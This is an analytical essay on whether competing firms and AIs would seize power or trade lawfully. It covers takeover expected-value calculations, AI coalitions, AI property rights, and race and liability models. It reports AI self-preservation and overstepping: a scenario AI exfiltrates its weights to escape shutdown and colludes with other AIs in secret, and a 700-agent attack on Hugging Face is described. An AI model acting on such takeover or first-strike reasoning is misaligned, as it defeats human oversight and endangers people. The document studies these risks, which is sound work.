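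Income isn't always the right measure of *s*. An AI that mainly wants to do its job well already gets most of what it wants, so seizing the economy would add little. An AI might also dislike risk. Suppose its lawful share is 0.1 and fighting would destroy 30% of output. If it were neutral about risk, it would need a 14% chance of success to justify a takeover attempt. If four times the resources were worth only twice as much to it, it would need a 38% chance. Takeover is therefore most attractive to an AI that always wants more resources and can get few of them lawfully.

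### Whether rival AIs would join forces

The calculation so far treats all AIs as one party. Suppose instead that three companies each have a group of AIs, and that the groups are equally strong and each have a lawful share of 0.2. If all three groups unite against humans, they have a 95% chance of winning and destroy 5% of output, so each group can expect about 0.30. All three would gain, but none can do it alone, and each has to trust the other two.

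People could try to break up the plot by paying for information. If one group of AIs warned them in time, its owners and the government could confiscate the other two groups' combined share of 0.4 and give the informer part of it. A reward of a little over a quarter of the confiscated property would make informing more profitable than joining the plot. The offer works only if AIs can own property and believe that people will pay.

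AIs that plot against humans must also worry about one another after they win. If a group of AIs thinks the chance that its partners will then rob it is more than about one in three, it does better to stay within the law. Hanson describes this fear of becoming the next victim, which is strongest among AIs that have different goals and no reliable way to hold one another to agreements.

Copies of one model may be much less of a threat to one another. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on only two models from one company, so the attack showed that closely related AIs can cooperate without permission, but it is much weaker evidence that AIs from rival companies would. The premise that AIs would coordinate is therefore more plausible if a few models do most of the work than if many companies train their own.

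### Thompson's case for restraint by stronger AIs

Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, grants much of the takeover argument in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). Thompson assumes a superintelligence that places no value on human welfare and wants to make as many paperclips as possible. To make them it needs zinc, which people own and which it can either buy or steal.

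He starts with a case in which governments can still punish the AI. If people lose less by punishing a theft than by tolerating it, the threat of punishment is credible and the AI buys its zinc. If they lose more by punishing it, the AI steals the zinc. He then considers three settings in which no government can punish the AI.

Each rival AI can take what it likes within its own territory but cannot rob the others. People can move some of their zinc production to a rival that takes less. If the local AI steals everything, it gains a lot once and much less in every later year, because people leave. People stay if it only skims, Thompson's term for taking part of the zinc.

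Suppose that stealing yields 100 units of zinc in the first year and 20 a year afterwards, while skimming yields 60 every year. Stealing gets the AI 40 more in the first year and 40 less in each later year. Skimming is at least as good if the AI values next year's zinc at least half as much as this year's, but an AI that values it less than that will steal.

Under a single ruler, people cannot leave, either because one AI is far stronger than its rivals (the lead premise) or because the AIs collude (the coordination premise). Thompson draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure ruler has an "encompassing interest" in his subjects' output. If the ruler takes everything this year, people have no reason to produce much next year, so by the same arithmetic as for skimming, he gets more by taxing them and letting them keep the rest.

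Thompson expects superintelligent AIs to be patient because they have no natural lifespan. He warns that giving AIs short-term goals, which Carlsmith thought might help, could instead encourage a powerful AI to take everything at once.

In the harshest setting, an AI has only one chance to take from people and no stake in what they produce later. It can take anything they have already made, but it can't steal zinc that nobody has mined. People therefore produce just enough for themselves and offer to mine more if the AI pays in advance. Thompson takes this idea of trade on credit from the economist Peter Leeson's research on bandits and traders in precolonial west central Africa. If the AI values the zinc at 50 on delivery and could get 30 by ignoring people and working elsewhere, it will pay in advance as long as waiting reduces the zinc's value by no more than 40%.

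Thompson says that people fare worse at each step. With governments in charge, people receive the market price. With rival AIs, they lose part of their output, though their threat to leave limits how much. Under a single ruler that limit disappears, and the AI can raise taxes until a further increase would bring in less. In the credit setting, people are afraid to keep a surplus, and an impatient AI leaves them at subsistence. The last step down is less clear than he suggests, because in his own model people who are paid in advance do as well as they would from ordinary trade, which is better than paying taxes to a ruler.

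Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if the AI is impatient and people can neither punish it nor leave. This is a useful reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because it shows that a hostile superintelligence might have selfish reasons to keep people alive. It is a much weaker reply to the takeover argument, because in all three settings AIs already have more power than any government and people can no longer correct them. Thompson even applies the ruler's logic to enslavement, in which an AI would give its human workers food, healthcare and education as long as this raised their output.

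#### Would human work still be worth having?

All three settings also assume that people make something the AI wants and can't get more cheaply without them. Thompson relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose an hour on some chips can produce either $100 of engineering or 10 kilograms of zinc, while a person can produce one kilogram of zinc an hour. Each kilogram the AI makes itself costs it $10 of engineering, so it gains by buying zinc from people for less than $10 a kilogram.

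The principle of comparative advantage compares trading with leaving people alone, but an AI strong enough to steal has a third option. If the land and electricity that support one person could run chips that earn $20 an hour, the AI would gain more by taking the land and electricity than by buying the person's zinc. Carvalho (2025) raises this possibility in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, warning that replacing people with machines might become "thermodynamically efficient" even where people have a comparative advantage. He also doubts that human skill will hold steady. In 2023, a new version of Google DeepMind's coding system went from matching the median competitor in programming contests to beating 85% of competitors, and Carvalho thinks such news will discourage students from learning to code.

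An AI's patience won't protect people once AIs can do their work. In the earlier example, the AI taxed people instead of robbing them because robbery would cut its income from 60 to 20 a year. If it could produce 60 a year by itself with the stolen mines, it would gain 100 at once without losing any later income, so even a perfectly patient AI would steal.

Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example by polluting. He suggests that people could pay it to pollute less, but they would probably have nothing to offer an AI that needs nothing from them.

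### Property and contracts for AIs

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, study an earlier stage, when AIs are roughly as capable as people and neither side can be sure of winning. They think current law makes conflict more likely because it treats an AI as its owner's property. A company would rather run an AI whose goals overlap 80% with its own than one whose goals overlap 40%, so it will retrain or delete the second one. If the AI resists, police and governments will support the company. An AI that understands this has a reason to strike first, and so do people who understand the AI's reasoning.

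They represent the conflict as a game in which each side can attack or leave the other alone:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The same is true for humans, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

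Legal penalties don't help in this game, because an AI that already expects to be deleted has nothing more to lose. This is a problem for Hanson's reliance on punishment, at least while AIs have no rights. However, he also advises against enslaving any AI that might resent it.

A law against deleting AIs would not reliably solve the problem. The idea is that people could still make AIs work for them, but would treat them well enough that the AIs did better by obeying than by fighting. With the numbers above, AIs might get 1,500 by obeying while humans got 3,500. But if an attack on a peaceful opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such bargain would be possible, because AIs would need more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000, and there would not be enough for both. Humans would also be tempted to repeal the law as soon as they felt safe.

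Humans and AIs can't just sign a peace treaty, because the winner of a war would leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them, as corporations can. For example, an AI might invent a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. If either side broke such a small bargain, the courts would still exist to enforce it.

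Each trade in the model is worth only 3 to each side, but the two sides can keep trading. After 1,667 trades, each has earned 5,001, more than it could have won with a surprise attack. This deters an attack only if the trading has no fixed end. Otherwise, both sides would plan to attack at the last trade, and so would have no reason to hold back earlier.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just require more trades. That is true only if the discount is very small. If each trade is worth a fixed percentage less than the one before, even an endless series has a limited total, and in this example the total passes 5,000 only if that percentage is below 0.06%. That allows a discount of about 20% a year with one trade a day, but only 3% with one a week. An AI's discount would have to include any chance that trade will stop, for example because people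 find a better AI.

Trade also doesn't remove the fear of a first strike, so the two sides need some reason to trust each other as well. If one side attacks, the other still gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by holding back. If future trade is worth 6,000 to each side, an AI should keep trading unless it thinks people are more likely than not to attack. If trade is worth only 5,100, a 10% chance of an attack is enough to make striking first the better choice.

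Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade promotes peace among people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But in these cases neither side could easily do all of the other's work, whereas AIs may eventually be able to do all the work humans do.

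In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib agreed with his interviewer, Daniel Filan, that the dilemma disappears if an AI is strong enough to win with few losses. Filan also asked whether a good reputation could replace contracts. Salib thought it could support some trade, but mostly in small communities whose members deal with each other repeatedly. A more basic problem for an AI at present is that its owner can legally take whatever it earns.

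Giving AIs property would raise *s*, the share they would risk by fighting. If an AI's lawful share rises from 0.01 to 0.3, it needs a 43% chance of success, instead of 1.4%, before it gains from a war that destroys 30% of output. But AIs could use what they earned to buy chips, hire people and gain influence, which would also raise *p*, their chance of winning. Giving them property therefore helps only if their share grows faster than their chance of winning.

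The game also has just two players. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a reply to Salib and Goldstein, argues that one united humanity facing one AI is too simple a model. Salib and Goldstein had partly answered this objection in advance by suggesting that the first human-level AI may crowd out investment in others, and that its copies may act as a single agent. If so, the model of competing firms is already wrong. If there are instead several AIs and several groups of people, an AI that owned property would have a reason to help people defend everyone's property, or to make a deal with the other AIs.

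### A deal between AIs

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, OpenBrain starts 2027 only a month ahead of its American rivals. By September its lead has grown, and its misaligned AI, Agent-4, realises that people may shut it down. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. China's leading AI, Deep-1, is also misaligned, and the two join forces in what the scenario compares to a corporate merger.

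Each of the two AIs would betray the other if it could seize power alone, but neither can, and without the alliance both would probably end up powerless against the United States. They run hundreds of thousands of copies side by side throughout the Chinese company's systems, so each depends on the other. Kokotajlo, who leads the project, wrote that he had not carefully considered this kind of cooperation before.

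The American government orders Agent-4's shutdown, but Agent-4 spreads its weights across the internet and offers its services to other countries. More than a dozen start to use it, and some put it in charge of weapons. Even so, the two AIs estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over. Waiting would lower their chances, because the Americans have more chips and a loyal AI, Elara-3, that is improving quickly.

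So Agent-4 and Deep-2, the successor to Deep-1, negotiate with Elara-3. They agree to leave Earth alone, and the three AIs divide the rest of the universe. Deep-2 gets half, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 looks after the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies. The White House approves the deal, but the AIs tell other governments only about an arms-control treaty. Because none of the AIs trusts the others, they design a new AI to enforce both agreements. Many of the governments that trusted Agent-4 and Deep-2 later fall to a world government led by the United States.

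The two AIs accept because a 10% chance of seizing everything is worth at most 0.10 to them, while the deal gives them 0.75. Elara-3 agrees, even though its side would probably win a war, because it cares about the people who would die and prefers a small, safe share to the risk of losing everything. The other two AIs care much less about the deaths or the risk, so they can get a large share of the future with a weak threat.

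In this story, the premise that AIs would unite against humans is partly true. Two misaligned AIs join forces, but a third sides with humanity, as defenders of competition hope. People survive and keep Earth, though most never learn what their governments have signed away. Rivalry partly protects people here, but only because one company happened to build an AI loyal to them.

A scenario can't show how likely any of this is. This one's main author is more optimistic about alignment than his colleagues, which is partly why Elara-3 turns out loyal. Kokotajlo found the scenario a little too fast and too optimistic. He thought the Americans might instead have kept racing and won, or a world war might have broken out.

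### When stronger societies stopped trading

The history of land disputes between white settlers and Native American tribes is a rough test of whether the strong keep trading with the weak. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' summary of Anderson and McChesney's *Raid or Trade?* (1994), treaties were frequent and battles rare from the founding of the United States until about 1830. After that, as the frontier moved west, war became the main way of settling disputes.

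Their explanation resembles the seizure calculation. According to The American Conservative, they expected more violence when fighting became easier, for instance because one side had better weapons, and more bargaining when a tribe's land rights were clear. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* adds that, at first, settlers who wanted land had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias. The standing army established during the Mexican War of the 1840s let settlers gain land while soldiers did most of the fighting and taxpayers covered most of the expense. Over the next three decades, battles outnumbered treaties.

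Thompson cites Anderson and McChesney's article as one of many studies that found people can cooperate without a government to enforce their agreements. The article supports him on the early decades, but trade gave way to war as the balance of power shifted, and the takeover argument predicts a much larger shift.

Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, concluded that the American government used its military strength to lower the prices it paid for tribal land, even when the purchases were peaceful. A count of treaties and battles would not show this. AIs might likewise keep signing contracts with people for years while the terms steadily worsened.

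Carvalho thinks the devastation of indigenous societies under colonial rule may be the closest precedent for what AI could do. Colonial governments took land and children and suppressed religious rituals, hunting, fishing and political institutions. Many communities could then neither keep up their old way of life nor find a place in the new economy. He believes AI could cause a similar collapse in what people can do for themselves, though he presents this as an unlikely extreme.

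The comparison with colonialism has limits. Hanson can reply that most change over the past century has been lawful, and that modern courts and property rights protect people far better than a treaty with a frontier government did. Unlike AIs, colonial powers also didn't have to worry about being switched off. But they often needed local workers, whereas AIs with good robots might not need any people.

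In Carvalho's scenario, wealthy humans whose AIs obey them take everything. He argues that rulers and owners have always depended on other people's labour. Feudal lords needed peasants to grow their food, and industrialists needed healthy workers who could read. He thinks elites accepted democracy and public education largely because of this dependence, and that AI could end the dependence. So even if AIs never seize power, their owners may stop sharing it with other people.

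## Whether competition makes firms more careful or less

Hanson relies on competing firms' AIs to keep one another in check, and on customers being able to switch suppliers if they dislike one. But a firm with close rivals also has a reason to hurry, and careful testing takes time. Whether competition makes AI safer depends largely on who suffers when a rushed AI does harm, and on how much of the damage its maker has to pay for.

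### What a careless firm has to pay

A careless firm can lose customers and have to pay damages. Insurance gives the firm a reason to reduce a danger before it hurts anyone, because an insurer can charge a careless firm more, demand an inspection before offering cover, or refuse to cover it at all.

Customers can reward a company for being careful only if they can see that it is. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated*, searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest companies for 24 risks of AI. They estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 companies acknowledge none of these risks. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. Almost no company in the sample mentioned the danger of racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety. A company may manage a risk without writing about it, however, and the sample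 left out several leading developers that were not publicly traded.

Outside graders supply some of the missing information. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the best overall grade and put it first in five of six areas. Customers who care about safety can use such grades to choose a supplier, but the grades are based partly on the companies' own survey answers.

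Courts can act on harms that nobody foresaw, but they can't collect more than a firm has. Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion builds an AI that could do $100 trillion of damage, roughly what the whole world produces in a year. If that happens, the firm loses everything, but its $1 trillion covers only one hundredth of the damage. Suppose also that another six months of testing would lower the chance of this disaster by one percentage point. That is worth $1 trillion to the world but only $10 billion to the firm's owners. If the delay would cost them $50 billion in sales, they gain by skipping the tests.

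| Possible harm | Most the firm can pay | Value to everyone of lowering the chance by one point | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million |
| $500 billion | $500 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| $10 trillion | $1 trillion | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| $100 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $10 billion |

If a firm has $1 trillion to lose, its interests match everyone else's for disasters that do up to $1 trillion in damage. Beyond that, a worse disaster gives the firm no more reason to be careful, because it has nothing left to lose. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

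Stricter liability law helps only with harms small enough for the firm to pay for. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a bill that would make frontier developers pay for catastrophic harm, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage, even if they had taken reasonable care. Victims would win lawsuits more easily, which matters a great deal for a $5 billion disaster, but a firm worth a trillion dollars still couldn't pay more than that in damages.

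Other commentators want to protect AI companies from lawsuits if they follow certain safety practices. The Institute for Law & AI considers this risky, because nobody knows how large the dangers are or how well the practices work. It notes that companies accused of negligence can already use good practice as a defence.

Compulsory insurance has the same limit. If the $100 trillion disaster had a 0.1% chance of happening each year, full cover would cost at least $100 billion a year, which would give the firm a strong reason to lower the risk. But no insurer could pay such a claim. A policy that pays up to $50 billion is still useful for a start-up with few assets, because it gives the insurer a reason to watch the start-up closely. It would change the behaviour of a trillion-dollar firm much less, because that firm already risks losing that much of its own money.

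In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed getting around the limit by charging firms extra for small accidents that could have been enormous. If an accident had a one-in-a-thousand chance of turning into the $100 trillion disaster, the court would add $100 billion to the damages, which a trillion-dollar firm could pay. Hanson proposed something similar in 2023, with damages that rise steeply the more an accident resembles the start of a runaway AI. Weil's proposal would require courts to estimate a probability that experts dispute. It also works only if small accidents come first, and an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to win would not cause any.

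### Why more rivals can mean less safety

Executives may take too little care even when their own survival is at stake, which ought to worry them more than a fine. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how this could happen. In the model, several firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of being first, which is worth a great deal. Safety lowers the chance that AGI causes an existential catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival. The catastrophe hurts every firm, whichever one causes it.

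When more firms share the same total resources, they spend more of the total on speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. To see why, suppose for simplicity that a firm's chance of building AGI first equals its share of the industry's total speed. If there are two equal firms and one doubles its speed, its chance rises from 50% to 67%, an increase of a third. If there are ten, its chance rises from 10% to 18%, or by about four fifths. A firm's safety spending also achieves less with ten firms, because nine times out of ten another firm's AI will arrive first.

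The model also has a critical number of firms above which they all race, even though each expects to lose by racing. Suppose ten firms compete for a prize worth $1 trillion, and the winner has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that costs each firm $1 trillion. A firm that races can expect to gain $80 billion from the prize and lose $200 billion from the disaster, for a net loss of $120 billion. If it drops out and the others continue, it still faces the $200 billion loss and has no chance of the prize, so it races. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". All ten would be better off if they all stopped.

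*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a different kind of model and also finds conditions under which firms rush to deploy AI at an expected loss. It concludes that private liability can still deter them if lawmakers design it correctly. Firms would have to pay, or set money aside, before a disaster, because nobody could collect enough from them afterwards.

According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, governments could reduce the risk by letting firms merge or by entering the race with a cautious public project. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, the extra resources can also make AGI safer, because each firm can put more into both speed and safety, but when there are many firms they make it more dangerous. This complicates the competing-firms model, which relies on a large number of rivals to stop any one firm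 from dominating.

The result depends on a large prize for being first. If AI improves in small steps and rivals match each step within months, as Hanson expects, coming first is worth much less, so firms have less reason to cut corners. The model's fixed pool of resources is also unrealistic, because a new AI company usually brings money and chips that its rivals didn't have. As Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the firms in this model each make one decision and cannot react to one another.

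### How much a common rule could slow the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) drops the fixed pool and gives every company its own chips. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Going more slowly gives safety researchers time to learn, and Gan defines the value of a month, *V*, as the danger that one more month of delay removes.

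A rule that covered all the companies, and aimed to maximise their joint profits, would keep slowing them down until *V* fell to *r*, the rate at which they discount future profits. A company that is racing accepts another month only if

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

*N* is the number of companies, *κ* measures how much an earlier arrival improves a company's odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The discount rate is multiplied by *N* because each company counts only its own share of the danger its speed adds. The last term reflects the chance to take the prize from another company. With three companies, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, *κ* at 0.075 and *π* at 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. That is 33 times the level at which a common rule would stop slowing them down.

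| Who sets the pace | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing companies | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing companies | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing companies | 27.7 months | 53% |
| A common rule that may add at most a year | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule with no such limit | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and chose *κ* so that three companies would race at full speed, so the table's figures are not estimates of the real risk. But if the risk is anywhere near that large, the table suggests that even a one-year delay would be very valuable, provided it applied to everyone.

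Companies respond to a safer technology by going faster, which offsets some of the benefit of extra safety work. If all three raised safety from 5% to 25% of their computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties or limit on speed, so in the model they race as fast as before.

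A company that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would. In the Chicago model, its rivals should slow down too if they believe its promise. In Gan's model, a small slowdown by one company makes its rivals slow down only if the prize is large compared with what each company keeps whether it wins or loses. With three companies, the prize has to be more than three times that amount, and with four, more than eight times. If the prize is smaller, the rivals speed up.

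Gan's result about open research is more encouraging for Hanson. If every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and each would add to a danger they all shared equally. They would then slow to the pace a common rule would set, even without the rule. Hanson expects methods to leak and rivals to catch up quickly, which is close to this case. But a lag of several months still gives companies a reason to race, and actually publishing discoveries would also help foreign competitors.

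### When rivals would hold back

Fudenberg and Koh show that two selfish firms can restrain each other without government involvement. In their model, safety research advances at a steady pace, and a disaster becomes possible whenever the leading AI is ahead of it. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm can see the other's progress and can speed up or pause at any time. If the risk is low, both race. At medium risk, they may race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other. At high risk, holding back remains stable but permanent racing does not.

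The risk from racing may have to be very high before firms do better by holding back together. Suppose racing would let both firms' profits grow by 10% a year, and safety research advances 40% as fast as AI can. Keeping pace with safety research would then let profits grow by 4%. Holding back together is better for the firms only if racing carries a risk equivalent to more than 6% a year, and even then each might be tempted to move ahead of the other. At a steady 5% a year, both would prefer to race. Most people would find that chance of catastrophe appalling, but the firms in the model count only their own profits.

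Restraint is also harder when firms can hide what they have built, because a firm that keeps a new model secret for longer can gain a larger lead before its rival reacts. Companies now keep their strongest models to themselves, so this kind of restraint is less likely than it would be if rivals could inspect one another's work.

Competition can make firms release AI too early, but it can also slow them down. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms release too early when the first to market gains a large advantage, and that this is more likely when their technologies are similar. But a firm may also wait to learn from its rivals' mistakes. Most leading companies train similar kinds of model in similar ways, which suggests that they are more likely to rush.

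### What companies did in 2026

Courts and public officials put pressure on AI companies. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, after Florida did in June, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI replied that its protections for young users lead the industry. Two days before the October suit, Character.AI, which sells AI companions, announced its bankruptcy. Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) noted that the company had faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors.

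It isn't clear how much the lawsuits contributed to Character.AI's failure, but other companies have reason to take notice. The case also shows how little money may be left for victims. In December the company announced a bid of just over $32 million for its platform, which will keep running if the court approves. A company worth that much could pay only about 3% of a $1 billion claim, so a firm can owe more than it can pay without threatening the whole world.

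Companies also compete for staff, and Dario Amodei thinks this makes them safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says he asked recruits who chose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices to give that reason to the companies they had turned down. He writes that after a few recruits did this, the other companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" but accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. His evidence is his own experience as head of a company that benefits from the story. His account is still plausible, because a few hundred researchers can matter more to an AI company than millions of customers.

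Anthropic had the best safety grades and a reputation for caution that helped it recruit, but in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that critics cited this decision. In the Chicago model, a company's promise to go slowly makes rivals slow down only if they believe it, and they have less reason to believe a promise that the company can withdraw.

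Five months later, more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The signers asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development, but they did not ask any company to slow down yet. They said "intense competitive pressure" prevents companies from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped with the wording.

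In October, representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic urged British members of parliament to regulate AI, as InternetUA's *OpenAI та Anthropic закликали британських законодавців регулювати ШІ* (2026) reported. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which heard them, had asked beforehand what prevents competition from causing a race to the bottom in safety. Its November report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that officials can examine a model before its release or learn about dangerous incidents. The report listed inadequate liability among ten gaps in British protection.

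Companies can ask for regulation for selfish reasons, and critics of a slowdown warn that rules could protect the existing leaders from newcomers. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that firms may instead want common rules because these relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. The two motives are hard to tell apart from outside. Still, over a thousand employees, including some who run the companies, said that the race keeps their companies from slowing down.

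The two sets of evidence mostly concern different harms. The lawsuits are about injuries to particular people, who can identify the company responsible and sue it, while the appeals for common rules are about a disaster that would hurt everyone and that no court could remedy. Competition probably makes firms more careful about injuring individuals and less careful about the risk of such a disaster. Firms don't ignore that risk altogether, since OpenAI halted its largest training run after the Hugging Face attack.

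Competition makes the takeover argument's lead premise less likely, because it is harder for one company to get far ahead when more companies have similar ability. But it also makes the detection premise more likely, because each company has less time to find out what goals its AIs have.

### Critch's chain of automated companies

Some people accept nearly all of the firm-based picture and still expect humans to lose control. The AI researcher Andrew Critch described how this could happen in a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. In his story, software helps managers make more profitable decisions. It works so well that companies let it manage staff directly, and it gradually replaces managers at every level, including chief executives. Companies that automate fully can negotiate and deliver faster, so the others have to copy them or lose business.

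The automated companies increasingly trade with one another. Some mine materials or generate power, and others build factories and robots, until together they can make everything they need. Critch calls this network a "production web". People get plenty of cheap goods, and workers who lose their jobs receive generous payments. But the companies trade too quickly for auditors to follow, and even their boards can't tell whether the companies still serve people or merely keep them content. It is also hard to sue a company for harm when it keeps lowering its prices.

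By the time people are sure that something is wrong, they depend on the companies for everything and can't stop them. The companies keep expanding and gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen. Nobody has planned this, and no company is far ahead of the others.

Critch mainly argues that the process doesn't depend on any one company. If a cautious board requires a person to approve every contract, a rival that signs contracts in seconds will take its customers. Fixing one company, or its AI, therefore changes which companies take part without changing the outcome. Critch wanted researchers to study such processes as well as the goals of individual AIs.

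One could object that this is an ordinary alignment failure spread over many firms. If each AI really served its owners, it would warn them of the coming disaster, and they would tell it to stop. But an owner who is warned may be in the same position as the firms in the Chicago model, and would lose a great deal by stopping alone without saving anybody. Loyal AIs could help owners negotiate a common rule better than they could by themselves, but couldn't make them agree to it.

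### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extended this argument from companies to the whole of society in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, cultures and governments have all depended on ordinary people, and that AI could end that dependence in all three without anyone intending it. People can also vote and choose what to buy, but these formal powers have depended on the fact that no society could run without people.

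Companies make what paying customers want, and most people pay with money they earn by working. If AIs do the work, wages fall as a share of income, and more of the spending comes from AI-run businesses that buy chips, electricity and land. People could grow richer and still lose influence. If their spending doubled while the economy grew a hundredfold, their share of demand would fall from nearly all of it to about 2%. Companies would then have little reason to make what people want.

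Culture changes as people copy some ideas and drop others. Ideas that badly harm the people who hold them tend not to last, because those people do worse or change their minds. AIs could come to write most of what people read, advise them and keep them company. An idea might then spread because AIs repeat it readily or because it holds people's attention, even if it harms them. New ideas might also appear faster than people could learn from experience which ones harm them.

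Governments have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. A government that collects most of its revenue from AI companies, and uses AIs to run its offices and police, has less to fear from a strike or a protest. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with countries that depend on oil revenue, whose rulers often give their citizens little attention. Elections might continue, but a government could more easily ignore the result and stay in power.

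Each area could correct the others. Voters could tax AI companies, for example, or public opinion could turn against a government that ignored its citizens. But AI companies with most of the money could also lobby the government and pay for the media, and a government that depended on their taxes would hesitate to restrain them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people would therefore lose influence in all three areas together. Each step might be sensible for the person taking it, such as a manager who replaces a slow department with AI or a minister who uses AI to get better advice.

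### Can owners and voters correct course?

Defenders of the competing-firms model can answer that people would still own the companies and elect the governments, even if they did no work. Shareholders could dismiss managers, and legislators could tax AI, share out the proceeds or ban some uses of it.

Events in 2026 give this answer some support. Nolan reports that American export controls led Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. So one country's government could still stop the most powerful AI companies from selling their best products. Voters have also begun to press for more government control. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that federal legislation had largely stalled, but that this could change when Democrats take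 control of Congress in January, after midterm elections in which voters showed they were unhappy about AI.

But competition can also hide problems from the people who could correct them. Anthropic had removed evidence from METR's report to protect its secrets from competitors, and the chair of the British committee asked about that evidence. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied that the committee could not have it either, and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. If the company's reason was sincere, as it may well be, competition was keeping elected representatives from information about the acceleration they were examining.

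Legislators also have limited reach. Most of the companies that build the most advanced models are American or Chinese, so the British parliament can't control how they do it. Countries compete too, and one that restrains its companies may fear that others won't restrain theirs. The American lawmakers behind what they call the three strongest state laws on frontier AI doubted that such laws were enough. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they wrote that coordinated efforts by the companies to slow down were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

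Owners face a similar difficulty. If a pension fund tells a company to keep people in charge, the company may lose business to competitors whose owners made no such demand, and the fund's members will object if their pensions shrink. Owners as a group might prefer human oversight everywhere, but they would need a law to get it. By then, legislators might depend on AI companies for revenue and on AIs for advice about AI regulation.

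So far the correction is late but still possible, and Kulveit and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Their argument is about what happens as people are needed less. They want governments to measure how much influence people still have, for example by tracking people's share of income, and to act while people can still insist on it.

The comparison with oil also offers some hope, because it shows that good institutions can survive when a government depends less on taxing its citizens' work. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it stayed one, putting much of the revenue into a public fund. AI would be a harder test, because Norway still needed Norwegians to staff its ministries, courts, newspapers and police.
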